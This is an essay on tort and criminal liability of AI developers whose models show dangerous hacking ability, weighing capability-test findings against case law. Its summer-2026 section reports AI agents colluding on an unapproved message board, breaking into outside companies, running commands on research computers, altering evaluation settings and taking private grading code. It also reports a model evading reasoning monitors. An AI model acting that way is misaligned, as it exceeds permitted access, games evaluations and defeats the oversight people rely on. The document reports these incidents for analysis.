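OpenAI's security experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they had Astra adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Attacking the operating system took less than 12 hours. Astra then wrote reports and patches, and OpenAI told the maintainers about the flaws.

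In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. One flaw it found would have let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These limits are hard to reconcile with the browser and operating system results, unless Irregular and OpenAI meant different things by "hardened" or Astra needed the longer runs that OpenAI gave it.

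OpenAI released Astra with several layers of safeguards. The model itself refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, which used prompts designed to defeat it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used classifiers and account monitoring, with tighter refusals for users it considered high-risk. At launch, the public could use Astra for defensive tasks such as reviewing code, while OpenAI blocked exploit creation, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

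OpenAI also listed the disasters it was planning for: an attack that spreads by itself through a widely deployed system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance costing billions of dollars. It noted that a user could combine individually permissible requests into a harmful whole. It also reported a new weakness in Astra, which sometimes evaded the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers instructed it to. OpenAI rated Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. They worked from a fuller report that OpenAI has not published, because parts of it could help attackers.

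In December 2025, Axios described OpenAI's Critical level as the one at which models are unsafe for public release. OpenAI's policy allows release at that level with sufficient safeguards, but anyone who relied on the Axios description would have been surprised nine months later.

### Other developers, and the record by date

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that Google tests how far a model could cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's own card, states that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyber risk but not its Critical Capability Level. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) states that the company assesses dual-use capabilities, which have both harmful and legitimate uses, including cybersecurity. Meta's published policy names cyber threats as a key risk because Meta belongs to the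 Frontier Model Forum.

Anthropic and OpenAI upgraded their strongest public models in November. Anthropic still offers a safeguarded model to everyone and a more permissive one to approved organisations (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again includes tests for Critical cyber capability.

| Date (2026) | Model | What the developer had found or said | Release |
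|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3 Codex | Treated as High | Deployed with safeguards for that level |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Could become a powerful tool for hackers | Selected defenders and software providers |
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Fewer guardrails, for security work | Vetted vendors and researchers |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | Its class of model presents significant risks | Public, with classifiers; suspended in June, back on July 1 |
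| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Strongest cyber capabilities Anthropic had released | Fable to the public, Mythos to vetted users |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Meets the Critical threshold | Public, with exploit creation blocked |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable needs strong cyber safeguards to be available to all | Fable to the public, Mythos by application |
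| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested again for Critical capability | Public |

### How far test results predict harm

Nearly all of these results measure what a model can do with its safeguards off. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with stronger security than the one Mythos Preview beat in April and no deliberately planted way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reported that both Astra models broke in on every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

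GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the cyber safeguards, and it warned in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on.

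So the test is good evidence of what an attacker could do with a stolen copy of the model, or with an equally capable open-weight model with its refusals removed. It is weaker evidence of what a criminal could do with an ordinary account. Like any capability test, it does not measure how often people get past the safeguards, how many of them want to attack someone, or how well their targets are defended. Matin's confidence about defended environments was a claim about targets' defenses, and he made it before any of the models in the table existed.

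### Misuse that developers have caught

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025), Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included health-care organisations and emergency services, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

Three months later, Anthropic described a larger operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). A group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets worldwide and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The model's findings were sometimes exaggerated or made up, which slowed the attackers down. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September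 2025, and banned accounts and notified victims as it investigated.

OpenAI sounded less alarmed in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025). It said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including those involved in scams and propaganda as well as hacking. It thought attackers were mostly using AI to speed up their existing methods, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models.

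These figures are a minimum, because a company can report only the misuse it detects. They also do not show how many of the attacks would have happened anyway. But they establish that Anthropic knew, months before it withheld Mythos, that criminals and state hackers were using its released models against real organisations, including some in health care. The models used in those attacks were much weaker at hacking than Mythos or Astra.

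### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers' models broke into outside companies' systems during tests, with no criminal involved. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, over which California is suing OpenAI. The attacking agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that around 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on July 19, changed the evaluation's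 settings and obtained private grading code, according to a company statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026).

OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the attack. It paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and held back certain larger runs until late August. After retrospective testing, OpenAI said it believed the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, which implies that the agents were working without them. It also built a new test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, adding decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Because OpenAI designed this test after the attack, the 56% figure does not show what the company knew beforehand. By the time it released Astra,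 though, OpenAI knew how capable the new model was and that its agents had attacked another company.

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between July 30 and September 9. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explained that testers had told the Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the error did not fully excuse the models, because they had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they did. The company released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 while these disclosures were under way. In their system card, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and cited the incidents as the reason.

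Meta and Google confirmed similar events. CNN reported the Meta incident in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026) that Google's model had entered three companies' systems.

These incidents provide some of the evidence that simulated networks cannot, because the targets were real organisations with real defences. A developer can no longer say that its models have succeeded only in a laboratory. The incidents are weaker evidence of what criminals could do with a public model, because the break-ins happened in tests that gave the models hacking tasks, and in OpenAI's case apparently without the safeguards applied to customers' requests.

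In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether future models should be kept internal. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

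## The case that a known capability is notice of harm

A defendant can be negligent if a reasonable person would have foreseen harm of the general kind that occurred and taken more care, even if the defendant did not know who would be harmed, when or exactly how. A developer that publishes a finding that its model can break into well-defended systems has described the hazard before any harm occurs. On the view that this finding is notice of harm, releasing the model with too little protection is negligent, and doing so repeatedly is reckless.

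### Foreseeing the kind of harm

The patient in the hospital case would have to show that a careful developer would have expected somebody to use the model to break into a network that people's safety depended on. She would not have to show that the developer foresaw this attacker or this hospital. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, developers will tend to help her case when they publish warnings, because they are acknowledging that serious misuse is possible. A ransomware attack on a hospital is close to the disruption of critical infrastructure that OpenAI's planning for Astra covered, and to a case Anthropic had reported in August 2025, in which a criminal used its coding agent to extort health-care organisations.

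A threshold finding also makes the danger specific. Before testing, a developer knows only that people commit crimes with computers and that AI might help them. After testing Astra, OpenAI knew that this model could build a working attack on a widely used browser in less than two days. This finding is strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable, but much weaker evidence that the precautions were inadequate, because the test did not measure the safeguards.

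One objection is that AI models are too unpredictable for anyone to foresee what they will do. Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI* that a developer cannot predict which error a model will make on a new input, and a user cannot predict the steps an AI agent will choose to carry out a vague instruction. If neither could foresee how the harm came about, a court that calls it foreseeable may be applying hindsight. According to Just Security, unpredictability also arguably shields developers from criminal charges that require knowledge.

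The usual reply to the unpredictability objection is that the law requires only the class of harm to be foreseeable, not the particular instance. A driver who speeds past a school can be liable without foreseeing which child will step into the road. Yao credits Anat Lior with applying this reasoning to alignment failures, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people who made or use it. Such failures are foreseeable as a class even when nobody could have predicted the particular one. The reply is stronger for deliberate hacking, because a criminal who asks for an exploit and gets one has received the output that the developer's tests were designed to measure. The objection had more force for agents that attack outside companies on their own initiative, but since the break-ins of summer 2026 no large developer can say it was unaware of that possibility.

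Yao accepts Lior's argument as a reason to think that developers owe some duty of care, but says it doesn't settle how to divide fault among the parties. California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding their share of fault by relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence.

Describing the harm in general terms can hurt claimants too, because under a broad enough description any manufacturer could be said to have foreseen almost any crime. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and another that makes sending email so efficient that a malware peddler reaches far more computers. He finds it highly implausible that the developer should be liable in either case merely because its model made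 the crime possible. A published threshold finding gives a claimant something narrower to rely on, because it identifies an ability that most software lacks and that the developer itself considered dangerous enough to need special safeguards.

### Care against other people's wrongdoing

In the hospital case, a criminal did the damage. Under section 19 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the common law that judges often consult, conduct can lack reasonable care if it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) give an uncontroversial example in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*. Owen hands his car keys to Duncan, knowing that Duncan is very drunk, and Duncan runs down Petra. Owen has been careless towards Petra, although Duncan was driving. By the same reasoning, a developer is careless if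 it releases a model that can hack and leaves the model's refusals easy to bypass.

Goldberg and Zipursky argue that section 19, combined with two other sections of the *Restatement*, creates a general liability for "negligent enabling" that courts have not accepted. Under such a rule, a fertiliser manufacturer that knew terrorists could turn its product into a bomb might owe damages to every victim of a bombing. When the owner of bombed buildings sued a fertiliser manufacturer on roughly that theory, a federal appeals court dismissed the claim in 1999. Courts have also rejected claims that phone manufacturers should pay for crashes caused by distracted drivers. The highest courts of New York and Illinois refused to hold gun manufacturers liable for shootings, and in 2005 Congress passed a law that protects the gun industry from most such suits.

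Those cases are a serious problem for anyone who treats foreseeability as enough for liability. The manufacturers could foresee the misuse, but the claims failed, mostly because judges held that the manufacturers owed no duty to the victims or that the link to the injury was too remote. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts apply foreseeability flexibly, and sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because liability seems unfair.

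The commentary to section 19, which Ramakrishnan quotes, also allows judges to intervene before a case reaches a jury. It says that much conduct that might tempt others to misbehave is "ordinary and normal", and that courts have therefore ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. A developer would presumably argue that selling access to a general-purpose model is also ordinary commerce. The best answer comes from the developer's own procedures. OpenAI had its internal advisory group review Astra's safeguards before the launch and kept exploit creation from the general public, and car dealers do nothing comparable before a sale. That answer may weaken as more companies release models with the same abilities. Ramakrishnan leaves open how far liability for misuse should extend, but he calls it indefensible to hold that developers should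 have none.

Negligent entrustment is a narrower and much better established rule. Section 390 of the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts* makes the supplier of an item liable for the resulting physical harm if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient is likely to use it dangerously because of youth, inexperience or some other trait. The item is almost always a car or a gun, and Owen's keys are a typical case.

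According to Goldberg and Zipursky, the rule rests on the supplier's continuing power to permit or forbid the item's use. For that reason, most states that have considered the question refuse to treat an outright sale or gift as entrustment, whatever the seller knew about the buyer. Vermont's *Vince v. Wilson* (1989) is a well-known exception. A woman gave her grandnephew money for a car although she knew he abused drugs or alcohol, had no licence and had failed several driving tests. The court let an injured passenger sue both her and the dealer.

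Negligent entrustment requires control, so a developer that runs a model on its own computers is much like an owner who lends out a car, whereas an open-weight release is more like giving the car away. Oddly, the doctrine would therefore apply most naturally to the kind of release that leaves the developer best able to prevent harm.

It would also require some knowledge about the user, and being certain that some users are criminals would not be enough. The developer's position changes once its monitoring flags an account for probing a hospital's network. If staff read the alert and leave the account open, they have done nearly the same thing as giving Duncan the keys. If nobody reads it, the patient would have to argue that the alert gave the company reason to know. A capability evaluation adds little to either argument beyond showing that the model was dangerous to lend.

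### How much care is enough

A company does not have to take every possible precaution, even against a foreseeable danger. The best-known test for which ones it must take comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. Under Judge Learned Hand's test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Where a company could choose among several levels of safety, each further step is required only if its added burden is less than the further harm it prevents.

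In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer faces a 2% risk of causing a $200 billion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $4 billion. The developer can choose one of three safety regimes, which cost $10 million, $50 million and $200 million and reduce the risk to 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% respectively.

| Safety regime | Total cost | Expected harm left | Extra cost of the step | Expected harm prevented by the step | Net gain |
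|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $4 billion | | | |
| Basic | $10 million | $2 billion | $10 million | $2 billion | $1.99 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | $1 billion | $40 million | $1 billion | $960 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | $200 million | $150 million | $800 million | $650 million |

Every step passes Hand's test. On these numbers, a developer that stopped at the advanced regime would be negligent, because it would save $150 million while leaving other people exposed to an extra $800 million of expected harm. The comprehensive regime still leaves $200 million of expected harm, which the developer would have to remove only if it could do so for less than $200 million. If the catastrophe happened despite the comprehensive regime, and no further precaution was worth its cost, the developer would not be negligent and the victims would need another basis for recovery,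 such as strict liability.

Ramakrishnan made up these figures to discuss a different problem, how a company behaves when it could not pay for the harm. His imaginary developer is worth $5 billion. If it expected to be liable whatever it did, moving from the basic to the advanced regime would cost it $40 million and reduce its own expected loss by only $25 million (half a percent of $5 billion). If it considered only its own money, it would stop at the basic regime. Hand's formula counts the whole $200 billion, including the part the company could never pay.

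The probability estimates are the weak point. The comprehensive regime would still be worth its cost if they exaggerated the risk fivefold, but not sixfold. The basic regime would be worth its cost even if the true risk were a hundred times smaller than estimated. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe to within a factor of five, so the formula supports cheap precautions much more strongly than the most expensive ones.

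The calculation matters even when the harm is not catastrophic. The chance that criminals will use a given model against any one hospital is tiny, but the developer owes care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, and the small chances add up. Evidence from testing and past misuse helps to estimate the risk. A finding of Critical capability suggests a larger possible loss, and reports that users have bypassed the safeguards suggest a higher probability of harm.

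The same finding can also increase the burden of safeguards. A model that is very good at finding flaws is valuable to people who want to fix them, and OpenAI has acknowledged that safeguards strict enough to stop every attacker would badly hinder those people. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter rules largely because it allows courts to consider such benefits. The notice argument is therefore strongest against a developer that did not use a cheap safeguard with little effect on legitimate users, for example by leaving its alerts unread.

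### Whether releasing a model can itself be negligent

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, doubts that a developer can be held liable for negligence if it has taken every available precaution and a substantial risk remains. As Ramakrishnan describes his argument, courts deciding negligence claims consider whether the defendant took the right precautions while doing something, not whether it should have done it at all. If a model causes harm through behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, there is no reasonable precaution that a court could fault the developer for omitting.

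Ordinary driving illustrates Weil's point. A truck driver takes a long route to the grocery store because the view is nicer. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk for very little benefit, but few judges would let a jury find him negligent for choosing that route if he drove carefully.

Ramakrishnan replies that the concept of negligence doesn't rule out such claims. Releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be described as a careless way of running an AI company. Judges protect the truck driver because society accepts the risks of ordinary driving, but no similar custom permits the release of a dangerous AI system just because its behaviour is hard to control. Juries would probably not notice the distinction anyway. Under California's standard instruction, they simply consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. Ramakrishnan also looked for a case in which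 an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. This is only modest support for his view, because the suits he cites are mostly recent ones about chatbots and suicide, and lawyers have good tactical reasons not to tell a jury that their client's product was uncontrollable.

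*Bolton v. Stone* (1951) is an early statement of the same principle in English law. A batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground, and it struck a woman in the road. Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. But the club won, because balls left the ground so rarely that the House of Lords thought the risk too small to require any precaution.

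*Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 decision of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, is the most useful American authority. Catherine Lance took the diet drug Redux for several months in 1997 and died in 2004 of pulmonary hypertension, high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Federal regulators had approved the drug, and its label prominently warned of the disease. Her mother claimed that Redux was so dangerous that Wyeth should never have sold it, but did not claim that the warning was inadequate. Wyeth answered that a drug company could be liable only for impurities or deficient warnings.

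The court rejected that limit by four votes to two. It described a manufacturer's duty as a continuum, from a warning, to a stronger warning if the known risks justify one, to keeping the product off the market or withdrawing it. A company breaches the duty if it sells a drug when it knows, or should know, that the drug is "too harmful to be used by anyone". Regulatory approval counts as evidence of care but does not make the company immune. The court was ruling on whether the law allowed such a claim, so it assumed the mother's allegations were true and did not decide whether Redux was that dangerous.

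*Lance* answers Weil's doubt in principle, because it treats the decision to sell as something a company can make negligently. The words "by anyone" would make it hard to apply to a model like Astra, though, because security teams can use Astra to find and repair flaws in their own systems, so some people plainly should have it. The comparison with drugs is also awkward because a harmful drug injures its user, while a hacking model works well for its user and injures somebody else. A court would have to restate the test, perhaps as whether the benefits of a particular kind of release outweigh the risks to outsiders.

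The continuum is easier to apply to AI models. The steps might run from refusals and monitoring, through vetted access, to no release, and the more serious the test results, the further a developer would have to go. Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted models to vetted users in April 2026, so a developer could hardly claim that its only options were to release a model to everyone or withhold it. A claimant would do better to argue that the developer should have chosen a more restricted release than that it should have withheld the model.

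### What repetition adds

A developer releasing its first capable model has test results and a forecast. By its fourth release, it also has a record of how people misused the earlier ones. If it knows that a safeguard has failed and relies on it again unchanged, its conduct begins to look like conscious disregard of a known risk, which is the usual basis for punitive damages. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), the Supreme Court of California ruled that a drunk driver could act with "malice", one of the state's grounds for punitive damages, without intending to hurt anyone, if the circumstances showed a conscious disregard of the probable dangerous consequences.

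The litigation over the Ford Pinto shows how a company's own tests can support such an award. The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) concerned a 1972 Pinto that stalled on a freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe and disfiguring burns. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel system was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, and there was evidence that the company could have fixed it cheaply. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, of which $3.5 million in punitive damages survived on appeal (Horvitz & Levy, *L.A. Times Story Mangles the Facts on Punitive Damages*, 2010).

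Ford's crash tests are more like tests of an AI model's safeguards than tests of its hacking ability. Ford sold the car with the weakness that its tests had revealed, whereas AI developers mostly measure hacking ability with the safeguards off and then release the model with them on. This difference weakens the comparison that claimants suing an AI developer would like to draw between its system cards and Ford's crash tests. A developer would be in much the same position as Ford if it found a reliable jailbreak before launch and released the model anyway, even though it could have blocked the jailbreak at little expense.

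*Grimshaw* is also in tension with Hand's formula, under which a company compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Ford had made comparisons of that sort, and the court treated its weighing of lives against profits as evidence of callousness. A developer that calculates honestly and reasonably leaves out a very expensive safeguard may still find it hard to defend that calculation to a jury.

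Criminal recklessness has been much harder to prove. Indiana's prosecutors made a similar argument about what Ford's executives knew, and lost. Just Security takes that acquittal as a sign of how hard it is to convict a manufacturer. It also cites a case in Tempe, Arizona, where a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and instead charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

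In *People v. Knoller*, by contrast, repeated warnings supported a murder charge against a dog owner. The trial judge thought murder required her to know of a high probability that someone would die, while the appeals court thought it enough that she had disregarded a risk of serious injury. According to the ABA Journal's *CA Supreme Court*, the state's highest court found the first standard too high and the second too low. It sent the case back, requiring that she had been aware of the risk of death and consciously disregarded it. The trial court later reinstated the murder conviction.

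Nobody is proposing to charge AI executives with murder, but the Knoller case helps to show that the number of releases matters less than whether the developer fixed what it knew had gone wrong. Knoller admitted that she was not strong enough to control the dogs, and she ignored every warning. The large AI developers have usually changed something after a warning. For instance, Anthropic added a classifier after the Fable 5 jailbreak, and OpenAI made Astra harder to jailbreak than its predecessor. These changes are evidence against conscious disregard even if they prove insufficient, though the developer may then still be negligent.

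Two Supreme Court cases from the 1940s deal with suppliers who kept selling to criminals. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), wholesalers sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers, and the government charged them with joining the distillers' conspiracy. The Court held that knowing their customers would use the goods illegally did not make the sellers conspirators without evidence that they also knew of the conspiracy.

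The Court reached the opposite result in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), upholding a mail-order drug company's conspiracy conviction for selling morphine to a doctor in a small South Carolina town who was supplying it illegally. The federal narcotics bureau had warned the company that such doctors were using it as a source, and had told it that an average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The company later sent this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. The Court distinguished *Falcone* partly because morphine, unlike the sugar in that case, is a restricted drug with an obvious potential for abuse. The quantities, the length of the relationship and the company's sales methods also allowed the jury to infer that the company intended to help the doctor break the law.

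The notice argument can draw on *Direct Sales* because the Court accepted that a more dangerous product makes continued supply more incriminating. A general-purpose chatbot looks more like sugar, while a model that its developer has restricted to vetted users because of its hacking ability looks more like morphine, although Congress, rather than the seller, restricted morphine. But conspiracy requires intent, a much higher standard than negligence or even recklessness, and the proof of intent in *Direct Sales* came largely from one customer's orders. The narcotics bureau had warned the company what kind of doctor to look out for, and the company's sales records showed that this customer was one. An AI developer would find the equivalent evidence in an account's usage logs, not in the results of a capability evaluation.

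## The case that a general capability is not notice of a particular wrong

Carmakers know that some of their customers will drive drunk, and phone companies know that drug dealers use their networks. Neither is liable for the resulting harm merely because it knew. Those who think a developer is at fault only once it learns of a specific misuse, or deliberately avoids learning of it, apply the same reasoning to AI. A developer can learn from a capability evaluation what its model can do, but not which of its users intends to attack a hospital.

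If general knowledge that a tool can be misused were enough to establish fault, every maker of a powerful tool would be at fault from the first sale, and could avoid blame only by selling nothing or by making the tool weak. Test results make that knowledge more precise, but it is still knowledge about the tool rather than about a particular wrong. Developers also can't simply leave out hacking ability, because a model that can repair software usually has some ability to break it. GPT-5.3 Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, was a coding model.

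Between 2023 and 2026, the Supreme Court decided three cases about companies that knew wrongdoers were using their products. The companies won all three, and no justice dissented from the result in any of them.

### Twitter and the nightclub attack

In 2017, an attacker for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. According to Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), one victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google. The family alleged that the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit, raise money and spread propaganda on their platforms for years, and that their algorithms had recommended ISIS posts to interested users. Federal law lets Americans injured by such attacks sue anyone who aided and abetted the attacks by "knowingly providing substantial assistance".

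In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, a family sued social media companies over an ISIS attack. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the Supreme Court, accepted that the family had adequately alleged that the companies knew they were playing some role in ISIS's activities. The claim failed because the companies had treated ISIS like their more than a billion other users, in a relationship Thomas called "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". He pointed out that criminals also use mobile phones and email, and that a phone company would not normally be said to aid and abet a drug deal, even if its conference-call feature made the deal easier to arrange. He also objected that the family's theory would let any American hurt in any ISIS attack sue over the same services.

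A helper can be liable without knowing about the particular wrong. Thomas contrasted the platforms with Linda Hamilton, the defendant in an older case, who laundered goods stolen by a burglar named Welch. She was not there when Welch killed a man during a burglary and did nothing specific to help with the killing. But her help was so systematic that she had assisted every burglary he committed, and a death was a foreseeable result. An AI developer has no such partnership with the criminals among its customers.

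The phone comparison is weaker for AI models than for social media. A phone network only carries the dealers' conversation, whereas a jailbroken model writes the exploit for the criminal. The Supreme Court left some room for this difference by suggesting that a company might be liable if it provided routine services in an unusual way, or sold a terrorist group "such dangerous wares" that the sale itself amounted to aiding a foreseeable attack. It cited the morphine sales in *Direct Sales* as a comparison. Unusual dealing might resemble the allegations in a case before the D.C. Circuit (2026), in which victims of attacks in Iraq claim that medical suppliers paid cash bribes to the militia that controlled the health ministry and gave it extra goods off the books. In both of the Court's examples, though, the seller deals with a wrongdoer it could identify. A developer that sells the same subscription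 to everyone is not obviously in that position, however dangerous its model.

### Gun manufacturers and unidentified dealers

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they had aided and abetted illegal sales to traffickers who supplied its drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. She had "little doubt" that some dealers made such sales and that the manufacturers knew it, but Mexico had not named the dealers or identified any particular illegal sale. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who supplied the dealers, and Mexico itself said that the manufacturers treated honest and rogue dealers alike. Mexico had plausibly alleged that the manufacturers could do more to find the rogue dealers and cut off their supply, but the Court held that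 this was not enough for aiding and abetting.

Kagan wrote that an "ordinary merchant" does not become liable for every criminal misuse of its goods, even if it knows that misuse will occur in some fraction of cases. To be liable, the merchant must also take steps to promote the crime. An AI developer releasing a model is in much the same position. Even if the developer is practically certain that somebody will misuse the model, that certainty about unknown customers is ordinarily not enough for aiding-and-abetting liability.

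Mexico also objected to military-style rifles, to guns with Spanish-language names and graphics that the cartels liked, and to serial numbers that criminals could remove. The Court answered that many ordinary people buy the rifles, that law-abiding Hispanic Americans may like the names too, and that federal law does not require tamper-proof serial numbers. A court would probably give a similar answer to someone who accused an AI developer of aiding a crime by training its model to write exploits, because professional security testers want exploits too.

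However, AI developers have no equivalent of the 2005 statute that shields the gun industry. According to Bloomberg Law's *Gunmakers Shielded From Mexico Lawsuit, Supreme Court Rules* (2025), that statute still allows a suit if a company knowingly broke the law and caused the injury. Mexico argued aiding and abetting to fit that exception. As The Volokh Conspiracy points out, the statute prevents plaintiffs from winning on negligence alone, so the Court had no reason to consider whether the manufacturers had been negligent. In a separate opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson relied on the statute and left open whether the same practices could amount to aiding and abetting in another context.

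The special statute is a good reason not to read the decision as a ruling on negligence, but a weaker reason to ignore what the decision says about aiding and abetting, because Kagan took her principles from cases that did not involve guns. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* presents the ruling as protecting routine business activity in general, and that reading seems fair for aiding and abetting.

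### Cox and its 163,148 notices

Cox Communications, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers, knew far more about individual misuse than the gun manufacturers did. Record companies hired MarkMonitor to trace illegal music sharing, and in about two years it sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to infringe copyright. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts but terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement. In the same period, it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The record companies also cited statements in which Cox employees seemed unwilling to act on the notices because they wanted to protect revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

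In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the Supreme Court threw out the finding of liability. Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it, as the file-sharing company Grokster had, or that the service was tailored to infringement, with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Thomas wrote that "mere knowledge that a service will be used to infringe is insufficient". Knowledge combined with a weak effort to stop the infringement is not enough either. Ochoa (2026) observed in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority had seemingly abandoned an established test under which knowledge plus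 a material contribution made a provider liable.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was far too narrow. She would have applied the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which knowledge can sometimes prove intent. If someone hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it, a court can treat the giver as having intended to help. Under this approach, Cox was not liable because each notice identified only an internet connection, so Cox could not tell which member of a household had shared the music or whether a neighbour had used the Wi-Fi. Sotomayor objected that the majority's rule would also protect a provider that sold a connection to a man who told it in the shop that a rival had cut him off for years of piracy.

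On launch day, an AI developer has a test report about its model but has not yet received any notices about its users. If 163,148 notices about particular connections did not make Cox responsible for what its subscribers did, it is hard to see how a test report alone could make a developer an accomplice to hacking. A model like Astra also has obvious lawful uses, so it is not tailored to crime in the majority's sense.

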